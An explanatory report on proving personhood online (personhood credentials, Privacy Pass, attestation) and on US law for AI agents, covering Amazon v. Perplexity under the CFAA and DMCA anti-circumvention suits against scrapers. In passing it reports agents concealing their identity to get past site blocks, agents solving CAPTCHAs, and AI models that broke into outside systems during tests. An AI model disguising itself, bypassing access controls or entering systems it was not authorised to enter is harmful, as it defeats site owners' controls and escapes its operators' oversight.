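Signatures cannot help a forum limit each person to one vote. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about them. Two of the paper's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI and the third at Microsoft, and both companies sell AI systems that add to the problem.

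When someone enrols in the system, an issuer checks that they are a person and that it has not already given them a credential. The person then stores the credential on a device. When they use it, the device gives the website a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they hold a valid credential without revealing the credential itself. The site can also check how many times that holder has signed up before.

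To count sign-ups without identifying anyone, the device can combine a secret k, stored in the credential, with the service's name s and a counter i:

pseudonym = F(k, s, i), where i runs from 1 to the service's limit

The outputs of the function F look random to anyone who does not know k. If a forum allows one account per person, the counter can only be 1, so a second sign-up produces the same pseudonym and the forum refuses it. Another site has a different name, so it receives a pseudonym that it cannot match to the forum's. Adler and colleagues require this to hold even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

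A limit of one per person would have prevented the repeat voting in Slashdot's 1999 poll. It also makes suspensions harder to evade, since a banned user cannot return under a new email address.

Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. If a site accepts m issuers and allows L accounts per credential, one person can open up to m × L accounts. With four issuers and one account per credential, that is four accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer would have too much power.

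The design assumes that AI cannot pass as a person offline and cannot break the cryptography. An issuer that enrols people by video call loses the offline check. The assumption about cryptography applies to particular algorithms, so issuers need a way to replace an algorithm if somebody finds a weakness in it.

### Passports, irises and phones

The issuer's initial check determines how reliable a credential is and who can get one.

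| Basis | What the issuer checks | Can it enforce one per person? | Who may be excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government identity | A passport, tax number or similar record | Yes, if the records contain few duplicates | People without documents |
| Biometrics, such as World ID | That a body has not enrolled before | Yes, if matching is accurate | People who cannot or will not give a scan |
| Device attestation | That a phone or computer is genuine | No, because a person can own several | People with old or modified devices |

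A government could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number without being able to trace its use. Many national identity systems lack this privacy protection. Estonia's card, for example, was not designed to hide which cardholder is acting. Adler and colleagues say British Columbia's Person Credential is closer to what they propose.

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, relies on biometrics. Its Orb device photographs a person's irises, and World compares a code derived from the images with the codes of people already enrolled. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) reported new funding of $52.5 million to extend World ID to organisations, consumers and AI agents. By October, World was introducing World ID for Zoom and several banks, according to Knudsen's Norwegian report *Denne løsningen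 skal «bevise» at du er et menneske* (2026). These announcements show commercial interest but not how often a World ID has stopped a fraud.

Device attestation is much easier to deploy because people already own the hardware. A chip in the phone signs a statement that the device is genuine and runs approved software. This statement gives the site only indirect evidence about the person using the phone.

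In April 2026, Google introduced Fraud Defense, the successor to reCAPTCHA. Google Cloud presents it as a way to measure and control agent traffic, with Web Bot Auth as one of its signals. Heise's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* reports that suspicious activity, such as a risky order, can prompt a QR code that the visitor must scan with a smartphone. Google's support page lists compatible phones but does not explain what data they send. According to the page, the check is experimental, and visual and audio challenges remain available as alternatives.

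A phone check stops an attacker who has no phones, but one phone can pass many checks. An attacker who buys a phone for $50 and uses it to pass 200 checks a day for a year pays about $0.0007 per pass, less than the $0.001 that spammers paid human CAPTCHA solvers in 2010. The check is much more effective if Google limits how often one phone can pass.

### Tokens that cap use without tracking

A site may be able to limit requests without proof that every visitor is a distinct person. Privacy Pass, a standard that Cloudflare has supported since 2019, lets visitors prove that they passed an earlier check without revealing which visitor they are. An attester performs the check, an issuer signs tokens, the visitor's browser stores them, and the site accepts one with each visit.

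The issuer must sign a token without seeing it, or it could recognise the token when the visitor spends it. One kind of Privacy Pass token uses a blind signature for this. Here is a simplified version with tiny numbers, in which every result is the remainder after division by 33:

1. The issuer's public exponent is 3 and its private exponent is 7. The browser picks a token, 5, and a secret number, 2.
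2. The browser hides the token by multiplying it by 2³. The result is 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and the browser sends 7 to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs by computing 7⁷, which leaves 28, and sends that back.
4. The browser divides 28 by its secret number, 2, to get the signature 14.
5. The site receives the token 5 and the signature 14. It computes 14³, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

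The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the site saw 5 and 14. Nobody can connect the two pairs without the browser's secret number. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long. The site records each used token and rejects it if it appears again, so a visitor with 100 tokens can make at most 100 visits.

In April 2026, Cloudflare put its use of Privacy Pass at billions of tokens a day, mostly for privacy relay services, which hide users' network addresses. It also described several weaknesses. If an issuer gives a client 100 tokens and the client turns abusive after two sessions, nobody can cancel the other 98. Sites also cannot tell an issuer that abusive visitors are using its tokens, which makes it hard for new issuers to earn trust.

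A token is also only as reliable as the check used to issue it. An AI agent that passes one CAPTCHA can use every token it receives in return to skip later ones. Tokens spare honest people repeated puzzles, but they do not make the original puzzle any harder.

Cloudflare is helping develop two successors. Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials are meant to let a client contact an issuer once and then make a limited number of unlinkable visits to a site. Anonymous Credit Tokens would let a client prove that it has a good history with a service without revealing which user it is. Neither prevents tracking by other means, such as cookies, network addresses or the timing of visits.

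### Lending a credential and delegating to an agent

A personhood credential proves that a person enrolled, but not that the person is present now, so someone could sell theirs to a spammer. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a service doesn't limit how often a credential can verify an account, much as paid workers now solve CAPTCHAs for bots.

Lending costs an attacker more when a site limits the number of accounts per credential. The scraper that needed 10,000 phone-verified accounts could buy them for $2,600. If the site allowed only one account per personhood credential, the scraper would need 10,000 different people, which would cost $50,000 at an assumed $5 a person. Once the site had banned those credentials, the scraper would have to find another 10,000 people. Credentials therefore limit large attacks much better than small ones, since someone running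 a single romance scam needs only their own credential.

Issuers can also make credentials expire or ask holders to authenticate again. This helps against theft, but a willing seller can authenticate whenever the buyer asks. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World's banking tools add liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera. Frequent checks make lending credentials less convenient, but they also interrupt honest users. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can fool identity checks based on selfies.

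Lawful delegation looks almost the same to a website as credential rental. A person who asks an agent to book a train and a person who rents a credential to a scammer have both let software use their credential. The cases differ in what the person agreed to and who controls the agent, but the credential records neither.

Adler and colleagues propose letting agents prove that they act for a real person. If an agent causes harm and its user does nothing, the site can suspend the user's credential, which prevents the user from verifying other agents there. This gives users a reason to supervise their agents. The credential also lets an auction site detect that five bidding agents belong to one person. But a dating site that forbids members to delegate conversations would still need behavioural detection, because a member can hand an account to an agent after sign-up.

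*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, proposes checking three things before an agent does anything important: who sent it, whether the person's permission covers this exact action, and whether the action is within the service's own limits. A bank might let an agent pay a regular bill but ask the customer to confirm a transfer to a new account. Loosemore argues that a service must rely on limiting the action when an agent uses the customer's browser and carries no signature.

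For many sites, this is more useful than knowing whether a human is clicking. A concert hall could sell four tickets per credential, whether or not the buyer used an agent. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, likewise argues that identity systems show a site who is visiting but not whether to let them in.

### People without documents or recent phones

Anyone who cannot get a credential may lose access to sites that require one. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identification, and warn that refugees may struggle to obtain a credential or keep it. They recommend several kinds of issuer, a way to recover lost access, and using credentials for optional features instead of basic ones. They also note that 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions, and that a well-designed credential could be easier for them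 to get. That would depend on issuers serving people who bring in little revenue.

The reCAPTCHA change already affects a smaller group, people whose phones don't support the new check. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) reports that on Android the check requires Google Play services version 25.41.30 or later, so phones without Google's software fail by default. iPhones need iOS 15 or later. People with unsupported phones can still choose a visual or audio challenge, so for now the new check need not lock anyone out. But if AI models become reliable at those challenges, Google will have less reason to keep offering them.

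### When an issuer is breached or coerced

With unlinkable pseudonyms, someone who breaks into the issuer's database may find out who enrolled, but not which sites those people visited. A breach is worse if the issuer stored biometric data, because people cannot replace an iris as they can a passport.

Stealing the issuer's signing key would be more damaging to websites. The thief could create any number of valid credentials, and a site could not identify them because the system is designed to make holders hard to tell apart. The issuer would probably have to replace its key and reissue credentials to every honest holder.

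A dishonest issuer could do the same thing deliberately. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to dissidents, or give extra ones to people who post on its behalf. Adler and colleagues recommend audits and a choice of issuers. Having several issuers helps people whom one has rejected, but it does not protect sites from fraud, because one corrupt issuer can flood every site that accepts its credentials. Sites would need to monitor each issuer and drop it quickly if abuse rises, even though its honest holders could then no longer use their credentials there.

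### Who decides which proofs count

A voluntary credential can become hard to refuse. Adler and colleagues argue that trustworthy users have a reason to verify their agents, so sites may come to suspect any agent that remains unverified. Meunier and Major, by contrast, write that an unsigned request reveals nothing about its sender. Their rule is safer while most people and many honest agents send no proof. If nearly every honest visitor eventually sends proof, sites will be tempted to suspect the rest, including people who could not enrol or had good reasons to stay anonymous.

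Whoever decides which proofs count could also gain considerable power. Agent Community, a website about agents, objects that Cloudflare's programme for signed agents is centralised and curated. Operators must apply, follow Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes inactive ones from the list. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* confirms that agents must comply with the company's policy as well as sign. Cloudflare helped write the standard, sells protection to websites and decided to remove Perplexity, so it has an interest at every stage.

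The protocol does not require Cloudflare's approval. Any site can fetch an operator's key and check a signature without a prior relationship with the operator. But small sites often let their security provider decide which agents to allow, so Cloudflare's list may matter more to a new operator than the open standard.

Critics of device attestation worry about Google and Apple for similar reasons. Kushnir (2026), writing for a company that sells a rival CAPTCHA, compares the new reCAPTCHA check to Web Environment Integrity, a 2023 Google proposal for browsers to certify the device they run on. Google withdrew the proposal after opponents objected that it would give device and operating system makers control over access to the web. The QR code check is narrower because it appears only in some cases and people can choose another challenge.

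Cloudflare acknowledges the danger that a system built to require proof of one thing, such as a solved challenge, could later require proof of another, such as an Apple or Google account. As a safeguard, it proposes that anyone should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. It writes that "we should stop" if attestation by certain manufacturers becomes the only accepted proof. It defends anonymous credentials by arguing that websites already impose barriers and that the alternatives, fingerprinting and compulsory accounts, reveal more about people.

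Cloudflare describes a trilemma in which a system can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once. The open web is decentralised and mostly anonymous, so a blocked visitor can return under a new identity. Logins make visitors accountable but no longer anonymous. Personhood credentials are meant to keep people both anonymous and accountable, which requires somebody to govern the issuers. Cloudflare wants that governance to be decentralised too, but concedes that nobody yet fully knows how to build it.

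## Unauthorised access: who enters a site when an agent acts for a user

A site may recognise an agent and tell its operator to keep it away, but the operator might send it anyway. The main US law against this is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which forbids unauthorised access to computers. Congress passed it in 1986 to deal with hacking. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Congress widened it in 1996 to cover any "protected computer", including one used in interstate commerce, which covers nearly every web server.

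The CFAA carries criminal penalties and also lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company that sues must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond the authorization it had, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Two items on that list matter most for agents. "Access" is about who entered the computer, and "without authorization" is about whether they had permission. If the defendant never entered the computer, permission is irrelevant. The best-known cases before 2026 were mostly about permission.

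### Power Ventures, Van Buren and hiQ

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had willingly shared their Facebook logins with the company Power Ventures. Facebook sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop, but it carried on. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users have consented. Access after the letter was therefore unauthorised, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The judges compared the company to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can ban him despite the friend's permission. The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

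In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the CFAA when he used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, because he was allowed to use the database. Under the Court's test, a person either is entitled to enter a system, or a part of it, or is not. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that someone who enters an off-limits file or database violates the CFAA, but someone who misuses information they were allowed to see does not. The Court did not decide whether a contract can close off access or whether that takes a technical barrier.

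In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had scraped LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in. LinkedIn had sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter and was running bot detection. The Ninth Circuit still ruled, at a preliminary stage, that the scraping was probably not "without authorization", because a page open to everyone requires no authorization to view. hiQ later lost on contract grounds.

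After these rulings, the CFAA gave a site little help in keeping outsiders off its public pages, but the site could revoke an outsider's access to pages behind a login by sending a letter. Amazon sent a letter when an AI company's agent began using Amazon customer accounts, which are behind a login.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

The agent belonged to Perplexity, the AI search company that Cloudflare accused of hidden crawling. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer much as Google Chrome does. Comet includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a user asks it to find batteries on Amazon, it works as follows:

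1. The browser on the user's computer loads the Amazon page.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as which link to follow.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which sends any resulting request to Amazon.

Amazon receives requests only from the customer's browser, but Perplexity's servers control what the Assistant does on Amazon's site. The legal dispute is over which of these facts determines who is accessing the site.

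Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release, and again after it, that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. It also tried technical blocks, which failed largely because Perplexity would not label the Assistant in its user-agent string, the text that identifies a browser to each site it visits. A label would have let Amazon block the Assistant while still admitting the same customer browsing by hand. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that Comet passed itself off as Chrome. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), replies that browsers, privacy tools and testing software leave out identifying strings every day.

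Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). Amazon argued in its complaint that trespass is just as unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick", according to MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025). Perplexity responded that only users of its Comet browser had accessed Amazon's servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

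On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity, regardless of what its customers had agreed to. The reasoning is the same as in *Power Ventures*. Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who writes about scraping, objected in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* that the order ignored everything new about the case, including whether an agent is more like a browser or a human assistant with a borrowed password.

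On 17 March, the day the ban was due to start, the Ninth Circuit put it on hold until the appeal is decided, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) reported that at the 11 June hearing, the judges doubted Perplexity's comparison between a request to Comet and a search in an ordinary browser, though they struggled with both sides' arguments.

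### The Ninth Circuit's argument

On 4 August 2026, the panel ruled for Perplexity and vacated the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents. Judge Milan Smith's opinion can be set out in five steps:

1. To "access" a computer is to enter it or a part of it. This definition comes from *Van Buren*.
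2. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Only the browser on the user's computer does.
3. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The Assistant is a tool, "however advanced" it is, so it cannot be the one who enters.
4. The person who enters is the user, with the tool's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions do not, by themselves, put Perplexity inside Amazon's computers.
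5. Perplexity therefore probably did not access Amazon's computers, and Amazon's claim would probably fail.

The court backed this up with the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule also applies in civil suits under the CFAA, because the same wording defines crimes punishable by prison. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity get in, and they doubted that Congress had meant an anti-hacking law to reach that far.

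Calling the Assistant a tool does not settle who entered Amazon's computers, because a burglar who uses a crowbar has still broken in. "Whoever" includes companies, so Perplexity could in principle enter those computers through software. The answer depends on whose tool the Assistant is while it shops. The facts support both readings, since the user asked for batteries but Perplexity's servers determined what to click.

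The route of the traffic can't settle the question alone either. A criminal who secretly controls a stranger's laptop and uses it to log in to the stranger's bank has plainly entered the bank's computers, even if the criminal's own machine never contacted them. If only the route mattered, any scraper could escape the CFAA by renting home connections through a residential proxy. Comet differs because the computer's owner asked it to shop. The ruling is easiest to defend if it rests on both the user's machine making the connection and the user giving the order.

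The court's reasoning on California's law is less thorough. The CDAFA also covers someone who causes a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include "causing input to" a computer. A company whose servers choose each click arguably causes input. The court replied that the law still concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user. It did not explain why the user and the company could not both have caused the access.

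Amazon also had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, that the balance of hardship favoured it, and that an order would serve the public interest. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. The judges found this abstract, and thought customers would blame the Assistant for a bad choice. They also wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

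### Amazon's case on permission and security

Amazon's position is much stronger on permission. As in *Power Ventures*, customers had consented, the platform had told the company to stop, and the company carried on. The August opinion distinguished that precedent without rejecting it, on the ground that the 2016 court had mostly analysed authorisation and had simply assumed access. Cooley adds a factual difference: Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

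ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) likewise stresses that the panel decided who accessed Amazon's site, not whether Perplexity had permission. If a court finds that another AI company did access a site, it could still follow *Power Ventures* and decide the rest of the case in the site's favour.

The panel also considered a case at the opposite extreme, *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a district court declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users. The extension did not contact Meta's servers. The Assistant's clicks do produce new requests, so it falls between the two precedents. The panel considered it closer to *BrandTotal* because Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon directly.

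In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, published between the hearing and the ruling, law professor Orin Kerr (2026) proposed a different way to decide permission, based on a test he had suggested in 2016 for shared passwords. Under that test, someone who uses another person's login is authorised if and only if they are acting as that person's agent. Kerr compared this to an employee who has a key to his boss's house to feed the pets, and who may use it for that errand but not for his own purposes.

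This test would probably cover Comet buying batteries that a customer had asked for, but not Perplexity using the customer's session to collect Amazon's prices for its own business. The test fits agents well because it depends on whom the software serves, so the result would be the same wherever the software ran. It is harder to reconcile with *Power Ventures*, which allows the platform to overrule the customer. The court did not have to choose between the two in its August ruling.

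Amazon's other main argument was security. It alleged that the Assistant sent customers' account data to Perplexity, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise retailers. Perplexity said that it stores login credentials on the user's device and never on its servers, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). This only partly answers the allegation, because a screenshot of a logged-in page can show an address or past orders even if the password never leaves the device.

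The appeals court described the evidence of cyber-risk that Amazon had submitted by March as limited. This does not mean that shopping agents are safe. A record of actual fraud or leaked data could change the result on harm, but would not change who "accessed" the site. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells through its own assistant, Rufus, and a tool called Buy For Me, and an agent that fetches one item and leaves bypasses the store's prompts to buy more.

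### Lawyers and campaigners on the ruling

The ruling pleased groups that defend people who build or use unofficial tools. The digital rights organisation EFF had argued, in a brief joined by Firefox maker Mozilla, that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon. The court credited EFF with the clearest description of the system. EFF also advises programmers, and reports that they often raise fears about the CFAA, even those who only make software that lets other people use websites in new ways.

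The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University was also concerned about journalists and researchers, who study platforms with scrapers and browser extensions that often depend on volunteers lending access to their accounts. On Amazon's reading, a platform could have made such research a hacking offence by sending a letter. That is a serious drawback, although a court could have protected many of these projects by adopting Kerr's test, without deciding that their makers never "access" anything.

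McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling because the judges, unlike the district court, addressed the fact that the agent was acting on a user's instructions. He also approved of their applying the rule of lenity, which he thinks courts tend to forget in CFAA cases. But he noted that the panel kept its decision narrow and did not overturn *Power Ventures*.

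Eric Goldman, a law professor, was less sure in comments published with McCarthy's post. He cited *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), which Ticketmaster won against a company that gave ticket brokers software for buying up scarce seats. As Goldman reads the murky facts, the company also relayed the brokers' requests through its own network addresses. He asked whether the new reasoning would have limited Ticketmaster to suing the brokers. If courts avoid that result by examining how much help each provider gives, he expects an unclear standard, inconsistent judgments and high legal costs.

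The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for news publishers, backed Amazon in a brief supporting the injunction. Goldman also saw some merit in Amazon's position, because the company had stated its wishes clearly and site owners need legal protection against hostile visitors. But he worries that owners will claim more control than they need, and that people will have to check a site's rules before doing ordinary things online.

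### Four variations

The panel limited its holding to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence before it, so small changes to the facts could matter. No court has yet decided the following cases.

Suppose the agent's browser runs on the AI company's servers, and the customer gives the agent a login and asks for the same batteries. The company's machines now contact Amazon directly, so the fact the panel relied on most no longer holds. If the company has also received a letter, its position is close to that of Power Ventures. Cooley warns that cloud-based agents carry more risk.

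A cloud agent's operator could still argue that its customers are the ones who enter a site, because they press the button. In *Cablevision*, a court held that customers of a remote video recording service made the copies for that reason, even though the service did the recording. But *Cablevision* was a copyright case, and recording a chosen programme leaves the operator less to decide than a shopping trip does.

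A ruling about liability may make agents harder to detect. Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit. Companies that follow this advice will put more agents in customers' own browsers, where they do the same job for the customer as cloud agents but are hardest to detect passively.

A user might tell a local agent to buy printer ink whenever the price falls below $20, then go to bed. The user's computer still makes the connection, and the user chose both the task and the limit, so the holding probably still applies. It is doubtful that it applies if the agent decides on its own to open an account at a shop the user has never mentioned. In its opinion, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the court wrote that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies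 on direction from the user.

An agent with more freedom to act on its own could expose a gap in the CFAA, which applies only to intentional access by a person. Suppose the agent counts as a tool and enters a shop's site while its user is asleep. If nobody at the company that built the agent chose that shop, it is hard to say whose intention a court should examine. Techdirt reports that lawyers see a similar problem with AI models that broke into outside systems during tests without any human deciding that they should. A court could fill the gap by treating the company as the one that accessed the site, since it designed the agent to act without being asked.

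When an agent running locally at a user's request solves a CAPTCHA, that doesn't change who made the connection. It matters more for whether the access was permitted, but a CAPTCHA doesn't fit neatly into *Van Buren*'s gates-up-or-down test because it admits anyone who passes, whereas a password admits particular people. On a public page, *hiQ* suggests that a barrier against bots does not make the page private. Behind a login, the site has already admitted the customer, and the CAPTCHA is a condition on how they browse. A site owner could argue that the gate is still closed to software because the test is meant to exclude it. Getting past the CAPTCHA may also raise a separate claim under Section 1201, the copyright rule on technical locks.

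**Bulk scraping with no user.** When a company copies ten million pages for its own purposes, no customer has asked for them, so the company cannot name anyone else as the visitor and the August ruling does not help it. The question is then whether the company had permission. *hiQ* favours the scraper on public pages, while *Power Ventures* favours the site when pages are behind a login. Using residential proxies should not change who entered, because the owner of a hijacked device, such as a television, did not ask it to visit the site.

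This also distinguishes the Comet case from Perplexity's dispute with Cloudflare. Cloudflare's test sites were open to anyone who had the address, so *hiQ* would make a CFAA claim difficult even if Perplexity's crawlers had hidden their identity.

### Users' liability and Amazon's next steps

If the user enters the site, it is the user who might lack permission. The court rejected Amazon's theory partly to protect customers from prosecution, but under the court's theory, only the customers accessed Amazon's computers. Goldman asked whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against them.

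Most customers seem to face little risk under the CFAA. They have accounts that give them access, and under *Power Ventures* breaching the terms of use is not enough to create liability under the Act. The risk would be greater for someone whose account Amazon had closed, or who had received a personal letter telling them to stay out. Customers may still be breaching their contract, and the judges noted in a footnote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service.

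On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case and overturn the decision, according to FindLaw (2026). Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" in its petition, Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court. The August decision concerned Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far, and it left open claims in tort and contract.

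Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit with a statement inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted Amazon's directly, the August ruling would lose its factual basis and the CFAA claim could revive.

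The ruling did not oblige Amazon to let agents in. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complained that Muse did not identify itself, so Amazon evidently recognised the agent some other way. Meta began testing signed requests about three weeks later.

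## Getting past a bot barrier as circumvention under US copyright law

The August ruling for Perplexity depended on who had entered Amazon's computers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) instead covers getting past a technical lock on a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998 to deal with digital piracy, such as DVD copying, and companies now use it against scrapers too. According to Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*, plaintiffs had filed more than twenty lawsuits by May 2026 over automated tools that downloaded YouTube videos and other web data.

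Platforms turned to Section 1201 partly because *hiQ* had made hacking claims over public pages hard to win. Ordinary copyright claims are little help to a site full of users' posts, because the site usually doesn't own the copyright in them. Section 1201 lets "any person injured" sue, and judges in both main cases have read that to include companies that don't own the works, though Tang and Lardner (2026), in *Why DMCA Claims Against Web Scrapers Face Long Odds*, expected the lack of ownership to hinder these claims too.

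The possible damages are also large, at $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. SerpApi, which scrapes Google's search results and sells them, is a defendant in both cases. It calculated that the minimum would total $7.06 trillion based on Google's own count of its queries, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

### What counts as a lock

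An access control stops people from reaching a work, while a copy control stops them from copying a work they have already reached. Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026) explains that Section 1201 treats the two differently:

| Type of lock | Getting past it | Supplying a tool designed to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Illegal | Illegal |
| Copy control | Legal under Section 1201 | Illegal |

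Someone who gets past a copy control may still infringe copyright by making the copy, but can argue fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. A site's barrier must count as an access control for the site to use Section 1201 against a scraper, and not just against the maker of the scraper's tools.

Legally, a measure "effectively controls access" to a work if a visitor ordinarily has to supply information, or go through a process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumvention means decrypting the work or otherwise avoiding, bypassing or disabling the measure without that authority. A website that displays other people's work may therefore have trouble relying on this law if those people never agreed to its barrier.

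Judge Dennis Saylor, in Massachusetts, had little binding precedent on these definitions when record companies accused the AI music generator Suno of circumvention. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, drew three principles from courts elsewhere:

- **A lock can control access even if some people may open it.** Film studios encrypted their discs, and licensed players could decrypt them. A company that decrypted the discs with other software had still circumvented an access control.
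- **A lock does not control access if another way in is open.** Lexmark's printers checked whether a toner cartridge was genuine. But anyone who bought a printer could read its software straight from memory, so the check did not control access to the software.
- **Using the authorised way in without permission is not circumvention.** In a 2004 case, a company entered a website with a password that belonged to someone else. The court held that it had bypassed permission to use the lock, but not the lock itself.

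The password rule makes Section 1201 narrower than the CFAA in one respect. Under *Power Ventures*, a company that uses a borrowed login after a site has told it to stop can be liable under the CFAA for unauthorised access, even if it has not bypassed a technical barrier.

### robots.txt and YouTube's cipher

The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and CNET, accused OpenAI of circumvention because its crawler ignored robots.txt. Judge Sidney Stein in New York dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (Sookman, 2025) quotes his comparison of the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". A crawler can reach the page without supplying any information or going through any process, and only has to disregard a request. Stein also held that disregarding the request was not circumvention.

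Ziff Davis then sought to amend its claim with more detail, alleging that OpenAI had encouraged sites to use robots.txt, found that obeying the file hindered OpenAI's work, and reconfigured its crawler to ignore it. Three days after the first ruling, Stein refused the amendment as futile because, even on those facts, robots.txt had no effect unless a crawler's maker chose to obey it.

YouTube has a more substantial barrier. According to the record companies, each video has a visible page address and a hidden file address, which YouTube encrypts with a regularly changing method called a rolling cipher. Suno has acknowledged that it downloaded audio from YouTube with open-source tools, but argues that the cipher is only a copy control because anyone can stream the songs for free.

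Saylor let the companies add their claim in August 2026. He reasoned that free viewing does not defeat the claim, since YouTube's own player may have to decrypt the file address before it can play anything. If so, the player is the authorised means of access, like the licensed disc player. He did not decide whether Suno's tools use a key that YouTube issues, which may not be circumvention, or bypass the cipher.

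Two other courts had already allowed similar claims. In January 2026, a court in California did so in *Cordova v. Huneault*, a case against people who allegedly copied and reposted public YouTube videos. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that in April, Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York allowed a claim against Udio, another AI music generator.

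The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal courts in New York, may soon address the question. Yout, a service for saving YouTube streams, asked a court in 2020 to declare it lawful and lost in 2022. According to Chambers, the trial judge relied partly on the absence of a download button on YouTube's page. That absence is weak evidence of a technical barrier. TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court’s Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees* reported this year that the appeal was pending.

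### SearchGuard

Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025 to stop programs from collecting its search results. When a query arrives from a source Google does not recognise, SearchGuard sends a JavaScript challenge, which is code that requires the browser to return information about itself and its user. A person's browser normally answers without the person noticing. SearchGuard can also show a CAPTCHA. According to Google, programs that send queries in bulk typically fail the challenge and get no results.

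SearchGuard, unlike robots.txt, can block visitors. It also differs from YouTube's alleged cipher because it tries to tell humans from bots, and the pages it protects mix copyrighted material with links and facts.

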